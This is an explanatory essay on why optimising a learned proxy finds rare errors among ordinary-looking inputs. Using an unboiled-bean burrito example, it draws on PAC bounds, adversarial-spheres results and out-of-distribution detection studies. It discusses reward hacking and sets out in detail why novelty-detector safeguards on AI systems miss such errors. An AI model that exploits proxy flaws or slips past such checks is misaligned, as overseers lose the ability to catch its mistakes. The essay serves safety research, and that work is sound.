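# Why search finds rare errors in a learned goal among ordinary-looking inputs

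## What is the argument, and which safety scheme does it target?

Many AI systems choose what to do by search. They generate candidate plans, answers or designs, score each one, and choose one that scores well. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a safe meal, so engineers collect examples, have people label them, and fit a scoring function to the labels. The *intended concept* is what the designers want the system to recognise or bring about. The *learned proxy* is the fitted classifier or scoring function that the system uses in its place. The examples come from a probability distribution D, called the *base distribution*. A proxy that does well in testing agrees with the intended concept on nearly everything drawn from D, but it can still disagree on some inputs.

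A planner searches by comparing options when it has a decision to make. A trained policy, such as a language model tuned by reinforcement learning, did most of its searching during training, as repeated updates shifted it toward outputs that the proxy scored highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which covers the statistics behind tuning chat models, uses u for the true utility of a response, which nobody observes, and r̂ for the reward model that developers estimate from people's stated preferences. A close fit between r̂ and the preference data guarantees little once the model is optimised against r̂, because optimisation changes which responses the model produces, and the new ones may be "rare or entirely absent" in the data used to estimate r̂.

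An obvious precaution is to have the system ask for help when it faces a situation it can't handle. A *novelty detector* scores how much a single input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Under *novelty-triggered abstention*, the system stops and asks a person only when that alarm goes off. An input that sets off no alarm is *typical-looking*, even if something else is wrong with it.

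Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, gave the rule a respectable formal version. They studied an agent that receives a stream of inputs, can make irreparable mistakes on them, and may ask a mentor for help. Their algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and shifts weight toward those that agree with the mentor. Before taking the action its current policy proposes, the agent measures the distance from the present input to the nearest earlier input on which the mentor chose that action, and it asks for help if the distance exceeds a set threshold. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's and its rate of asking both go to zero, provided that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary online learning could handle. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in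 *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to environments where one action can make later states permanently unreachable.

Such a rule may well catch many errors. The argument against relying on it alone is that it misses some, and a search would run into those more often than by chance.

### The burrito problem

The worry first appears as a caveat to a safety proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the proposal in *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital. Suppose a teacher has a class of numbers in mind and accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 but rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and admits far fewer numbers. "Primes between 3 and 19" is narrower still but slightly more complex. "Only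 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest rule that fits, but it is useless for finding new examples. A conservative concept is a rule between these extremes that is fairly simple and admits little.

Yudkowsky applied the proposal to the burrito problem, in which an AI system is shown five burritos and five other things and must then make a real burrito that people can safely eat. The simplest rule that separates the ten might well allow a burrito laced with botulinum toxin, since none of the five negative examples contained any. Adding such a burrito to the negative examples would help with botulinum but not with ricin, and adding one with ricin would still leave radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would instead stay close to the five good burritos, none of which was poisonous, and allow just enough variation for a sixth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano quoted an early draft of this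 passage in a comment of 16 March (Christiano, 2016), so the proposal is at least that old.

MIRI took up the idea in its research agenda of the same year, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "conservative concepts" among eight open problems and asked how to train a classifier whose concepts exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. In their example, a system has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. When asked for a screwdriver, it should make a fairly average one, even though a tiny one would be cheaper. They observed that searching for what the classifier approves most confidently tends to reach edge cases that the training set covers poorly, and thought good anomaly detection might help. A later essay, *Open-Category Classification*, tried to turn the burrito passage into a training penalty on the share of the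 input space that a classifier assigns to any known class, so that the classifier would answer "I don't know" for most of the rest.

In a talk about the agenda, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor said that a conservative system might reject some good sandwiches but would not make the riskier mistake of accepting "toxic or otherwise bizarre" ones. Her wording implies that all toxic sandwiches are bizarre, but much of the trouble comes from toxic food that is not bizarre.

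Yudkowsky anticipated this difficulty. He wrote that if designers rely on conservatism to restrain a powerful search, the search may find loopholes in it, and that "even a simplish and conservative concept would still include some dangerous instances". He suggested two remedies. The first was to define conservatism so that an option counts as exceptional if it is the only conservative option with the property being searched for. The second was to flag non-conservative steps and refer them to the user, which amounts to novelty-triggered abstention. The second remedy doesn't close the loophole he had just described, because the system would not flag a dangerous burrito that passes as conservative.

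Christiano (2016) doubted that conservative concepts needed separate work. He argued that everything depends on whether there is a burrito judge, a process people can actually run to find out whether something is a good burrito. With such a judge, a learner that could pick out definite burritos would earn high reward by making them, and so would avoid doubtful ones without being told to. Yudkowsky asked about poisons the judge's builders did not know about. Christiano replied that a judge who examined only about one burrito in a hundred could use some fifty times the producer's resources on each. He called finding a winning strategy for the judge the biggest open problem in his approach. Such a judge, if it could be built, would test the burrito itself, so its verdict would not depend on how unusual the burrito looked.

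### The argument, with beans

Suppose a planner looks for burrito recipes that are cheap and take the cook few minutes of work. It may use only recipes that a classifier approves as safe, and the classifier learned from 100,000 labelled recipes. D is the distribution of recipes that people ordinarily write, and one in 100,000 of these puts dried kidney beans into a slow cooker without boiling them first. Beans prepared that way can poison people because a slow cooker may not get hot enough to destroy their toxin, but the classifier approves the recipe anyway.

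The inputs that the learned proxy approves and the intended concept rejects form the *divergence region*, written B, and its probability under D is ε:

$$B = \{x : \text{the proxy approves } x \text{ and the intended concept rejects } x\}, \qquad \varepsilon = \Pr_{x \sim D}(x \in B) = 0.00001.$$

(The figure is drawn as if the bean recipes were the classifier's only wrong approvals.) B is *rare*, which means only that its total probability under D is small. A recipe in B need not look unusual, since cooks often use kidney beans and slow cookers together. The dangerous recipe is a safe one with a line of instructions missing. Omitting that line also saves the cook a pan and much of the work, so a planner that ranks recipes by effort will place the dangerous version above the safe one.

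The argument then runs as follows.

1. The learned proxy approves some inputs that the intended concept rejects.
2. Some of those inputs are typical-looking.
3. A search for high-scoring options picks these typical-looking errors far more often than a random draw from D would.
4. The system's only safeguard is novelty-triggered abstention.

The system will therefore sometimes act on a wrong option without asking anyone, and far more often than one would expect from the proxy's error rate on ordinary data.

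The argument depends mostly on the claim about search. Without it, there is only a proxy with a few undetected errors, which occur at a rate of at most ε. In the kitchen example, that means at most one bad dinner in 100,000, which may be better than a human cook would manage. Search could raise the risk above ε, by an amount that depends on how many recipes the planner compares and how many safe ones score as well as the beans.

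Search amplifies an error only when what makes an option wrong is linked to what makes it score well. The beans meet this condition because the omission that makes the dish dangerous also saves work. If the classifier instead missed a toxic but expensive imported mushroom, a planner that favoured cheap dinners would serve it less often than a random draw would. The argument also requires the favoured errors to look typical. If the planner's ranking favoured only the outlandish members of B, the detector would catch them and the conclusion would not follow.

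### The more familiar failure

Most writing on the hazards of optimising a learned goal instead describes a search that leaves the training distribution altogether. Yudkowsky's usual example is a system that learns its goal from pictures of smiling faces and turns all the matter within reach into molecule-sized smiles. Taylor and colleagues quote a general explanation from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system controls, optimisation often drives the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* therefore predicts that the best-scoring options under a wrong goal will be "strange, weird, and extreme". For the recipe planner, such an option might be a burrito the size of a grain of rice, which costs almost nothing and takes no time to fill.

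Current work on language models also mostly addresses this kind of failure. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation turns small flaws in a proxy into systematic exploitation as the policy moves beyond the region where the proxy is reliable. One of the central remedies in the survey is a drift budget, which limits how far the policy may move from a trusted reference distribution.

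Abstaining on novel inputs is a sensible defence against rice-grain burritos, and even a modest novelty detector would be good enough. The phrase "rare or entirely absent", from the statistical account of chat-model tuning, covers two situations that need different safeguards. A kind of response that is entirely absent from the data will often look strange enough to trigger the detector, but one that is merely rare may look like everything around it.

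The two failures are also connected. *Edge instantiation*, an article on extreme solutions, describes how, when designers foresee one perverse solution and forbid it, the best remaining option is likely to be perverse in some other way. A novelty detector forbids a great many solutions at once. If the planner discards every candidate that would set off the alarm and keeps searching, it is looking for the highest score among typical-looking recipes, and that set includes unboiled beans. This is less of a problem for a planner that stops at the first alarm and waits for a person.

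### Which schemes are in range

The target, then, is a system that looks at one input at a time, asks whether it resembles the training data, and has no other check. Several schemes that sound similar fall outside it. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* would have the system ask when more than one plausible rule fits the examples, which can happen on a perfectly ordinary input. Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* (2016) describes a system that either answers or hands the question to a human when the question is too different from its training data. That sounds like novelty detection, but the test is a ratio. The system relies on the classifier for an input x with probability

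$$\min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\right\},$$

where p_train(x) is the probability of x in training, p_test(x) is the system's own prediction of how likely x is to come up now, and d is a constant that sets how much risk to accept. Suppose the planner picks the bean recipe a thousand times as often as cooks write it. With d set to 1, the classifier would get to decide on it only once in a thousand times, however ordinary the recipe looked. The catch, which Taylor acknowledged, is that the system needs accurate predictions of what it is about to see.

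The algorithm from 2024 is closer to the target, although it also queries the mentor at random now and then in order to learn. Its guarantee rests on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization: what the mentor did on one input is nearly as good on a similar input. Write m(x) for the mentor's action on x, and μ for the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. Then for some constant L and all inputs x and x′,

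$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Let x′ be the bean recipe with the boiling step and x the same recipe without it. The mentor serves x′ and throws x away. Copying "serve" from x′ to x would do great harm, so the right-hand side has to be large. Either the system represents recipes so that one missing line puts x and x′ far apart, in which case the alarm goes off and the cook is safe, or L is very large. The theorem still holds when L is large, but its guarantee takes many more rounds to become useful. The bound on added risk grows in proportion to L and shrinks with the number of rounds T roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions the system uses to describe its inputs. With only three dimensions, a tenfold larger L requires about ten million times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

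## How can a well-trained proxy still be wrong on ordinary inputs?

The argument begins with the claim that the learned proxy approves some inputs that the intended concept rejects. For the recipe classifier, that depends partly on whether the training data happened to include the dangerous beans. Each labelled recipe is an independent draw from D and misses the unboiled-bean recipes with probability 1 − ε, so all m of them miss with probability

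$$(1-\varepsilon)^m \approx e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

With m = 100,000 and ε = 0.00001, the training set contains mε = 1 such recipe on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 37%. If it contains none, the classifier has to generalize to the beans from other slow-cooker dinners, nearly all of which are safe. The engineers would need about 300,000 labelled recipes to have a 95% chance of collecting at least one example.

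The calculation works because anyone could describe this group of recipes before training began. It doesn't work for "whatever the trained classifier gets wrong", because the same data helped to select the classifier. *COS 511* (Bigham, 2003), notes on a lecture by the computer scientist Rob Schapire, explains this tempting mistake. Two standard ways to avoid it are to test the finished classifier on new examples and to allow for every classifier that training might have produced.

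### What a clean test proves

Suppose the finished classifier makes no errors on m fresh examples. A classifier with error rate ε would do this with probability (1 − ε)^m, which falls below 5% once mε exceeds about 3, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report operations without complications. After a clean test on 100,000 recipes, the bound is about three errors in 100,000, three times the rate of the bean error. A classifier that approves the beans would pass that test 37% of the time.

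The rule gives much weaker assurance about small groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, applies it to age and gender subgroups as well as to a whole trial. If 200 of the test recipes use a slow cooker for dried kidney beans, a perfect record on them shows only that the error rate among such recipes is below 1.5%.

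The other approach uses the training data itself. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce, and suppose it is finite, with |H| members. A classifier whose error rate is above ε fits all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so the chance that at least one such classifier fits them all is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

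$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

Karlin (2017) proves this bound in a few lines in *CSE 522*, a set of lecture notes on learning theory. If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any classifier in H, then ln|H| is about 693. With δ = 0.05 and 100,000 recipes, the bound is then 0.7%, about 700 times the bean rate. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, the formula gives about 111, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

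Both results bound the average error over D but don't locate the errors. An error rate of 0.00001 could come from isolated mistakes across all kinds of recipes, or from one small group that the classifier always gets wrong. Two classifiers could both fit the data but disagree about the beans.

### Too few labels

Natural data seems to contain many small groups. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for instance, contains many species, photographed in close-up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail of them are rare, a pattern researchers have confirmed in image collections with finer annotations. Any sample from such a mixture will include some subpopulations only once and miss others completely.

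Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 groups, where the i-th most common group has frequency proportional to 1/i. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one from their group. The probability that the next example comes from a group missing from the sample is also about 17%, by the Good–Turing estimate.

Seeing one example may not be enough either. Feldman's central point is that a learner cannot tell from one example whether the group it comes from has a frequency near 1/m, and so is worth learning, or is so rare that it hardly matters. To get close to the best possible accuracy, the learner has to memorise examples of both kinds. The bean recipes have a frequency of exactly 1/m. If the training method treats isolated labels as noise, the proxy will probably still approve these recipes even if one appears in the data with the right label. According to Feldman, the need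 to memorise is why compressing a model, or limiting how much it can retain about any one person, can reduce accuracy more on less frequent groups.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, applied similar reasoning to facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model, which has only learned to imitate text, to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A wrong birthday looks just like a right one. The result is for facts that follow no pattern, and it doesn't apply to a model that always answers "I don't know". *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studied the link empirically and kept only the qualitative relationship, because the coefficients varied a good deal with the model and the data.

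Recipes follow patterns much more than birthdays do, so a classifier will judge many unseen groups correctly by analogy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far theoretical results of this kind carry over to typical datasets. Because of the long tail, a classifier has probably not seen some groups, but it gets an unseen group wrong only if analogy also misleads it, as it does with the beans.

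### Labellers who share a mistake

Suppose the people who label the recipes all believe that a slow cooker makes any bean safe. They will mark the dangerous recipe "safe", and more labels will only reinforce the mistake. If the same people label the test set, the test will count the classifier's wrong answer as correct. The 3/m rule then bounds how often the classifier disagrees with its labellers, not how often it disagrees with the intended concept. A majority vote removes independent mistakes but not a shared one.

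There is some experimental evidence that people can share the same errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples (ordinary-looking inputs constructed to make a model misclassify them), describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They took image classifiers trained to resist small alterations and searched for alterations that still changed the classifiers' answers. The same alterations changed the judgments of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random alterations of the same size had no effect. Because people saw the pictures so briefly, the experiment doesn't show how often labellers who take their time make the same mistake.

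### A deciding feature that nobody recorded

Karlin's notes point out that blood pressure, temperature and similar indicators are unlikely to settle whether a person has a particular disease. Similarly, a recipe's text can fail to settle whether the dinner is safe. If it lists "kidney beans" without saying whether they are tinned or dried, one cook will use tinned beans, which the factory has already heated enough, and another will put dried beans in the slow cooker, which is unsafe. The divergence region must therefore be a set of dinners, because the text doesn't determine which ones belong to it. If one cook in a hundred uses dried beans, approving the recipe is wrong 1% of the time, and a classifier that reads only the text can't avoid that error without also rejecting the 99 safe dinners.

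The label can also lack important detail. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) gives the example of a medical imaging model that developers train and evaluate on a broad disease label. The model may do well overall but systematically fail on a rare, clinically important subtype. Because the evaluation uses the same broad label, the score will not distinguish these failures from other errors.

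### A boundary slightly wrong in many dimensions

Even with plenty of correct labels and all the relevant features, a classifier can also draw its boundary in slightly the wrong place. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), better known by its earlier title, *Adversarial Spheres*. They trained networks to tell apart two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. They spread points evenly over each sphere, so no point on a sphere was less typical than the rest.

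A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and then classified 20 million new ones without an error. By the 3/m rule, this puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million. The researchers then started from correctly classified points and moved them in small steps toward higher loss, returning them to the sphere after each step. This search found points that the network misclassified. On the inner sphere, the nearest error found was on average 0.18 away from a random point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

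A simpler network makes it possible to see what went wrong. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which after a rotation of the axes has the equation

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1.$$

Here the z's are the coordinates of a point and the α's are coefficients set by training. The network is right on every point only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside that range. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰, although a caption in the same paper gives 394 coefficients outside the range and an error rate of 10⁻¹¹.

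The test missed this because a random point in 500 dimensions spreads its length over all the axes, so coefficients that are too high cancel those that are too low. The sum is then close to the average coefficient on the inner sphere and 1.69 times that average on the outer one. If the average is 0.8, the sums are about 0.8 and 1.35, safely on the correct sides of 1. The errors don't cancel for a point that lies mostly along one axis with a badly set coefficient. Random sampling would almost never produce such a point, but a search that follows the loss can.

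Gilmer and colleagues also proved that on this task any model with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points, however those errors are arranged. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.1.

These results may not fully carry over to other learners and other data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) used a method based on distances between points and argued that it almost solves the spheres task with a modest amount of data. The errors in the experiment were therefore partly due to how the networks learned. Gilmer and colleagues also found that no such tight limit holds for handwritten digits. They described a hypothetical set of errors with 1% probability that lay, on average, 6.59 from a typical image, whereas the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away.

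### More data and larger models

More data and larger models shrink ε to a large extent. With a million labelled recipes instead of 100,000, the expected number of unboiled-bean recipes rises to ten and the chance of having none falls to about one in 22,000. In Feldman's example, the probability that the next draw comes from an unseen group would fall from 17% to about 2.4% with ten times as many samples, and to roughly one in a million with a hundred times as many.

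That rapid fall depends on a fixed list of 50,000 groups. People keep inventing recipes, and if the tail extends past those groups, a group with a frequency of one in a million now has a 37% chance of being absent from the data, as the beans did before. For any finite m, the probability of missing a given group is above zero. More data of the same kind also won't correct a belief that all the labellers share or supply a feature that nobody recorded.

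More data did work for the simpler network on the spheres, where training on 50 million points brought all 500 of its coefficients into the right range. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it from a perfect solution and continued training, the search could find errors again after 1,000 steps. Training minimised the average loss, which kept falling while the worst case got worse. *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) measured how much data it takes to remove such errors on a similar artificial task. Going from 20 dimensions to 100 multiplied the data needed by almost 100, and in 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough. In 100 dimensions, adding 20,000 discovered errors to 100,000 training points made no difference to how often the search succeeded.

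Model size has a less consistent effect. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 models that match images with text. It measured overall accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in two tests with misleading cues. The harder test used composite pictures in which a car's background and a nearby object could both suggest the wrong type of car.

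| Rank correlation with | Overall accuracy | Worst group, one misleading cue | Worst group, two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Three models with overall accuracy between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst group in the harder test. Careful data selection seemed to help more than size. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion examples averaged 79% on that group, compared with 54% for those trained on a somewhat larger unfiltered collection. All these models were open, with at most 3.6 billion parameters, and none was trained for the specific task, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

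Other recent work also finds uneven errors. In *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis models, overall accuracy ranged from 92% to 99% and accuracy on the worst subgroup from 66% to 91%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) tested models with up to 90 billion parameters. The larger ones had higher average accuracy, but the gaps between subgroups remained and sometimes widened. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), language models such as GPT-5.1 predicted people's views, and their errors were generally larger for less prevalent groups. Narrowly defined groups were not always harder to predict, though. Many of the models predicted young men with little formal education no worse than their generation as a whole, perhaps because such men are well represented in the training text. The error rates in these studies are thousands of times higher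 than that of the bean recipes. They are evidence that errors are concentrated in particular groups, but they don't show how small such a group can be.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether scale would eventually remove such errors. In an exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Yudkowsky predicted that a powerful search could still find errors on inputs that "look like typical members of the training distribution", whatever realistic amount of computing power went into training. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger model, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought that with enough of both, training on adversarial examples would probably work. The spheres offer some support for the first part of his guess. In 2,000 dimensions, a network half the size needed for a perfect solution still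 had estimated error rates of 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one, so developers who judge a model by random testing would have no reason to build the larger one.

Someone who already suspects the beans can fix that error by labelling a hundred bean recipes, instead of waiting for them to turn up among ten million random ones. The difficulty is knowing which groups to suspect. Feldman notes that the groups that matter to a learner may not match any category a person would name. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation* observes that most methods for helping groups on which a model does poorly need someone to specify those groups, at least when tuning the method, and proposes a method that doesn't. It improved accuracy on the worst group in the paper's tests, where the researchers knew which groups to check.

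## Why does a novelty detector pass these inputs?

The argument works only if the novelty detector passes the bean recipe. People install novelty detectors to catch things that seldom happen, but whether one catches the recipe depends on what it counts as unusual and how it measures that.

### Three meanings of "in distribution"

Engineers call an input "in distribution" when it belongs with the training data, which can mean at least three things. The loosest meaning is that the input is possible under D, as the bean recipe is, because people sometimes write it. This is hard to check from a finite sample. Test images almost never lie inside the region that the training images span, so Guérin, Delmas and colleagues concluded in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that only the training examples themselves are unambiguously in distribution.

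A stricter meaning is that D has a high enough density at the input. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a small region can have a high density and still contain very little probability.

The third meaning is that the input belongs to the *typical set*, which contains the inputs whose log-density is close to the average for draws from D. If p(x) is the density at x and H is the average of −log p(x) over D, then x is in the typical set when

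$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \tau$$

for some chosen tolerance τ. This differs from high density because the densest point of a distribution may be one that almost never turns up. For a bell curve in d dimensions, with variance 1 along each axis, the density is highest at the centre. Yet nearly every draw lies at a distance of about √d from the centre, because there is so much more volume out there. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, which would put the typical distance at about 55.

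*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain why a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to its own training pictures, yet never generated anything that looked like a house number. The paper proposes testing for typicality instead of density, and the test caught several such cases. It also shows that the test can fail, however many inputs it receives, when the typical set of the new distribution lies inside that of the old one. An example would be a planner that served only bean stews of average probability density.

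Typicality is also hard to define outside simple distributions, as *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) pointed out. Even for the bell curve, it depends on what one measures. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the centre is very atypical if one measures distance from it, but perfectly typical if one measures the average of the coordinates.

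### From a score to an alarm

A density detector fits a model p̂ to the training data and uses −log p̂(x) as its novelty score. A feature-distance detector takes the numbers that a trained network computes just before its final answer, called features, and measures how far they are from those of the training data. A common version computes the mean feature vector μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. With e(x) for the features of x as a column vector, the score is

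$$s(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c),$$

the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class. Simpler versions use the distance to the nearest training example. A confidence detector looks at the probabilities that the classifier gives to the possible labels and scores the input by 1 minus the largest of them.

Engineers usually set the threshold by running the detector on ordinary examples that they kept out of training, so they don't need any dangerous ones. They choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, say 1%, and put the threshold at the score that 1% of those examples exceed.

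At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector flags 1,000 of every 100,000 ordinary recipes for the system to ask about. The one bean recipe could be among them, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't by itself explain why the detector misses it. The detector will catch the recipe if its score is among the highest 1,000, which has a 1% chance of happening if the score is unrelated to the error.

### Rare inputs with ordinary densities

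Suppose D spreads points evenly over a unit square. The intended concept approves every point whose horizontal coordinate is below 0.5, but the learned boundary is at 0.50001. The proxy therefore wrongly approves a strip 0.00001 wide and 1 high, which has a probability of 0.00001, the same as the bean recipes. The density is 1 throughout the square, including the strip. Since −log p(x) is 0 at every point, the strip also belongs to the typical set.

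A perfect density detector gives every point in the square the same score. A real one's scores vary slightly because of noise in its training sample. It flags about 1% of the square, but the strip is no more likely to fall in that 1% than any other strip of the same width. Measuring the distance to the nearest training example doesn't help either. With 100,000 training points, that distance averages about 0.0016, roughly 160 times the width of the strip.

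A confidence detector would probably catch this error, because the strip lies beside the learned boundary, where classifiers tend to have the lowest confidence. If the alarms cover the 1% of the square closest to the boundary, they cover the whole strip. Suppose instead that the intended concept rejects a strip between 0.25 and 0.25001, deep inside the approved side, and that no training point fell there. The proxy will approve that strip and everything around it with high confidence. The beans are more like this second strip, since the classifier approves them because they resemble many safe slow-cooker dinners.

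A detector that flagged rare combinations of ingredients and methods, instead of low densities, would flag most recipes if it flagged every combination as rare as the bean error. A kitchen with 40 ingredients allows 658,008 different sets of five, so the average set is already several times rarer than the bean error, even before the choice of method. Grouping recipes more coarsely reduces the alarms but doesn't eliminate them. In Feldman's example with 50,000 groups, a system that flagged every input from a group missing from its data would still flag 17% of inputs.

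With text, the dangerous version may even have a higher density than the safe one. Suppose a language model supplies the densities, and one in 200 slow-cooker recipes for dried kidney beans leaves out the instruction to boil them. Leaving it out lowers the log-probability by ln 200, or about 5.3. If the instruction has ten words and each has on average about a one-in-20 chance of coming next, including it lowers the log-probability by about 30. The recipe without the instruction is then about 50 billion times as probable as the same recipe with one particular wording of it. Safe recipes are still about 200 times as common in total, because the instruction can be worded in so many ways.

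A typicality test would be unlikely to detect the difference of 25 either. If the log-probabilities of individual words vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, the total for a 200-word recipe has a standard deviation of about 42.

Density also depends on the coordinates engineers use to describe the inputs. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) makes this point. In the square, coordinates that stretch the wrong strip to a thousand times its width would cut the density there to a thousandth and set off the alarm. But an engineer would need to know where the error was to choose those coordinates.

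Li and colleagues give a similar example with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of breed frequencies makes each dog look about 100 times as novel as each cat. Ignoring breeds would be better for detecting animals that are neither dogs nor cats, but it would be a mistake for someone worried about one dangerous breed.

### What real detectors measure

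Real detectors also miss inputs that people would readily call novel, even when nobody has searched for inputs that fool them. Li and colleagues argue that the two most common kinds of detector don't establish whether an input came from a different distribution. One kind measures how far the network's features are from those it produced in training, and the other measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels to give.

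They measured performance by *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned to separate cats from vehicles using features that dogs share, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

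To find out how much of a detector's error comes from its features, the researchers ran an oracle test. They took features from networks trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained a linear classifier to separate ordinary images from novel ones. A real detector can't be trained this way because nobody has the novel images in advance. They counted the oracle's remaining error as irreducible. For the largest model they tested, trained on internet-scale data, that error was still above 5% on a difficult set of new classes. "Irreducible" may be slightly too strong, as a more flexible oracle might find differences that a linear one misses.

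Sometimes the features did contain the difference, but the detector gave the relevant ones too little weight. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the researchers needed the novel images to choose those features, and the best choice for one kind of novelty made the detector worse at finding others.

Confidence did not reliably separate novel images from ordinary ones. Pictures with several objects, and so several correct labels, got low confidence even though they came from the training distribution. Across 14 models and three collections of novel images, a confidence threshold that passed 95% of ordinary images also passed 66.5% of the novel ones.

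A recipe classifier could fail on the beans much as the network failed on the dogs. If nearly all the slow-cooker dinners in its data are safe, it can fit their labels without a feature for whether the cook boiled the beans.

Li and colleagues recommend directly estimating the probability that an input came from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, this depends on the ratio of the input's probability under the other distribution to its probability under D. The ratio in Taylor's *Conservative classifiers* is the inverse of this one. A detector that has only the training data cannot calculate either ratio.

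### If the detector were perfect

Even if engineers overcame these difficulties and built a detector that flagged every input from outside the training distribution and nothing else, it would never flag the bean recipe, because people write such recipes and D includes them. A detector that flagged 1% of recipes at random would do slightly better, since it would flag this one 1% of the time.

Guérin and colleagues drew the general distinction. They define the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs on which it is right,

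$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where Ω(x) is the true answer. A novelty detector should flag inputs from outside the training distribution, while a *failure detector* should flag inputs outside the scope. In one of their examples, a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes was right about 93.7% of the unaltered test pictures. A perfect novelty detector would have passed all the other 6.3%. When the researchers brightened the pictures somewhat, accuracy fell to 80.4%. It's unclear whether the brightened pictures count as novel, but a detector that rejected all of them would discard about four right answers for every wrong one.

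They then compared six detectors, using two network designs and 27 collections of novel or altered images. Very good results at finding novelty could give a false impression of safety, and didn't show which detector was best at catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) noted that even the training set usually contains some examples that the classifier gets wrong. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training example gives these a score of zero, the lowest possible. Guérin and colleagues found that removing them before fitting the detector improved it. This only helps with errors that the labels reveal, and the classifier was probably never trained on a labelled bean recipe.

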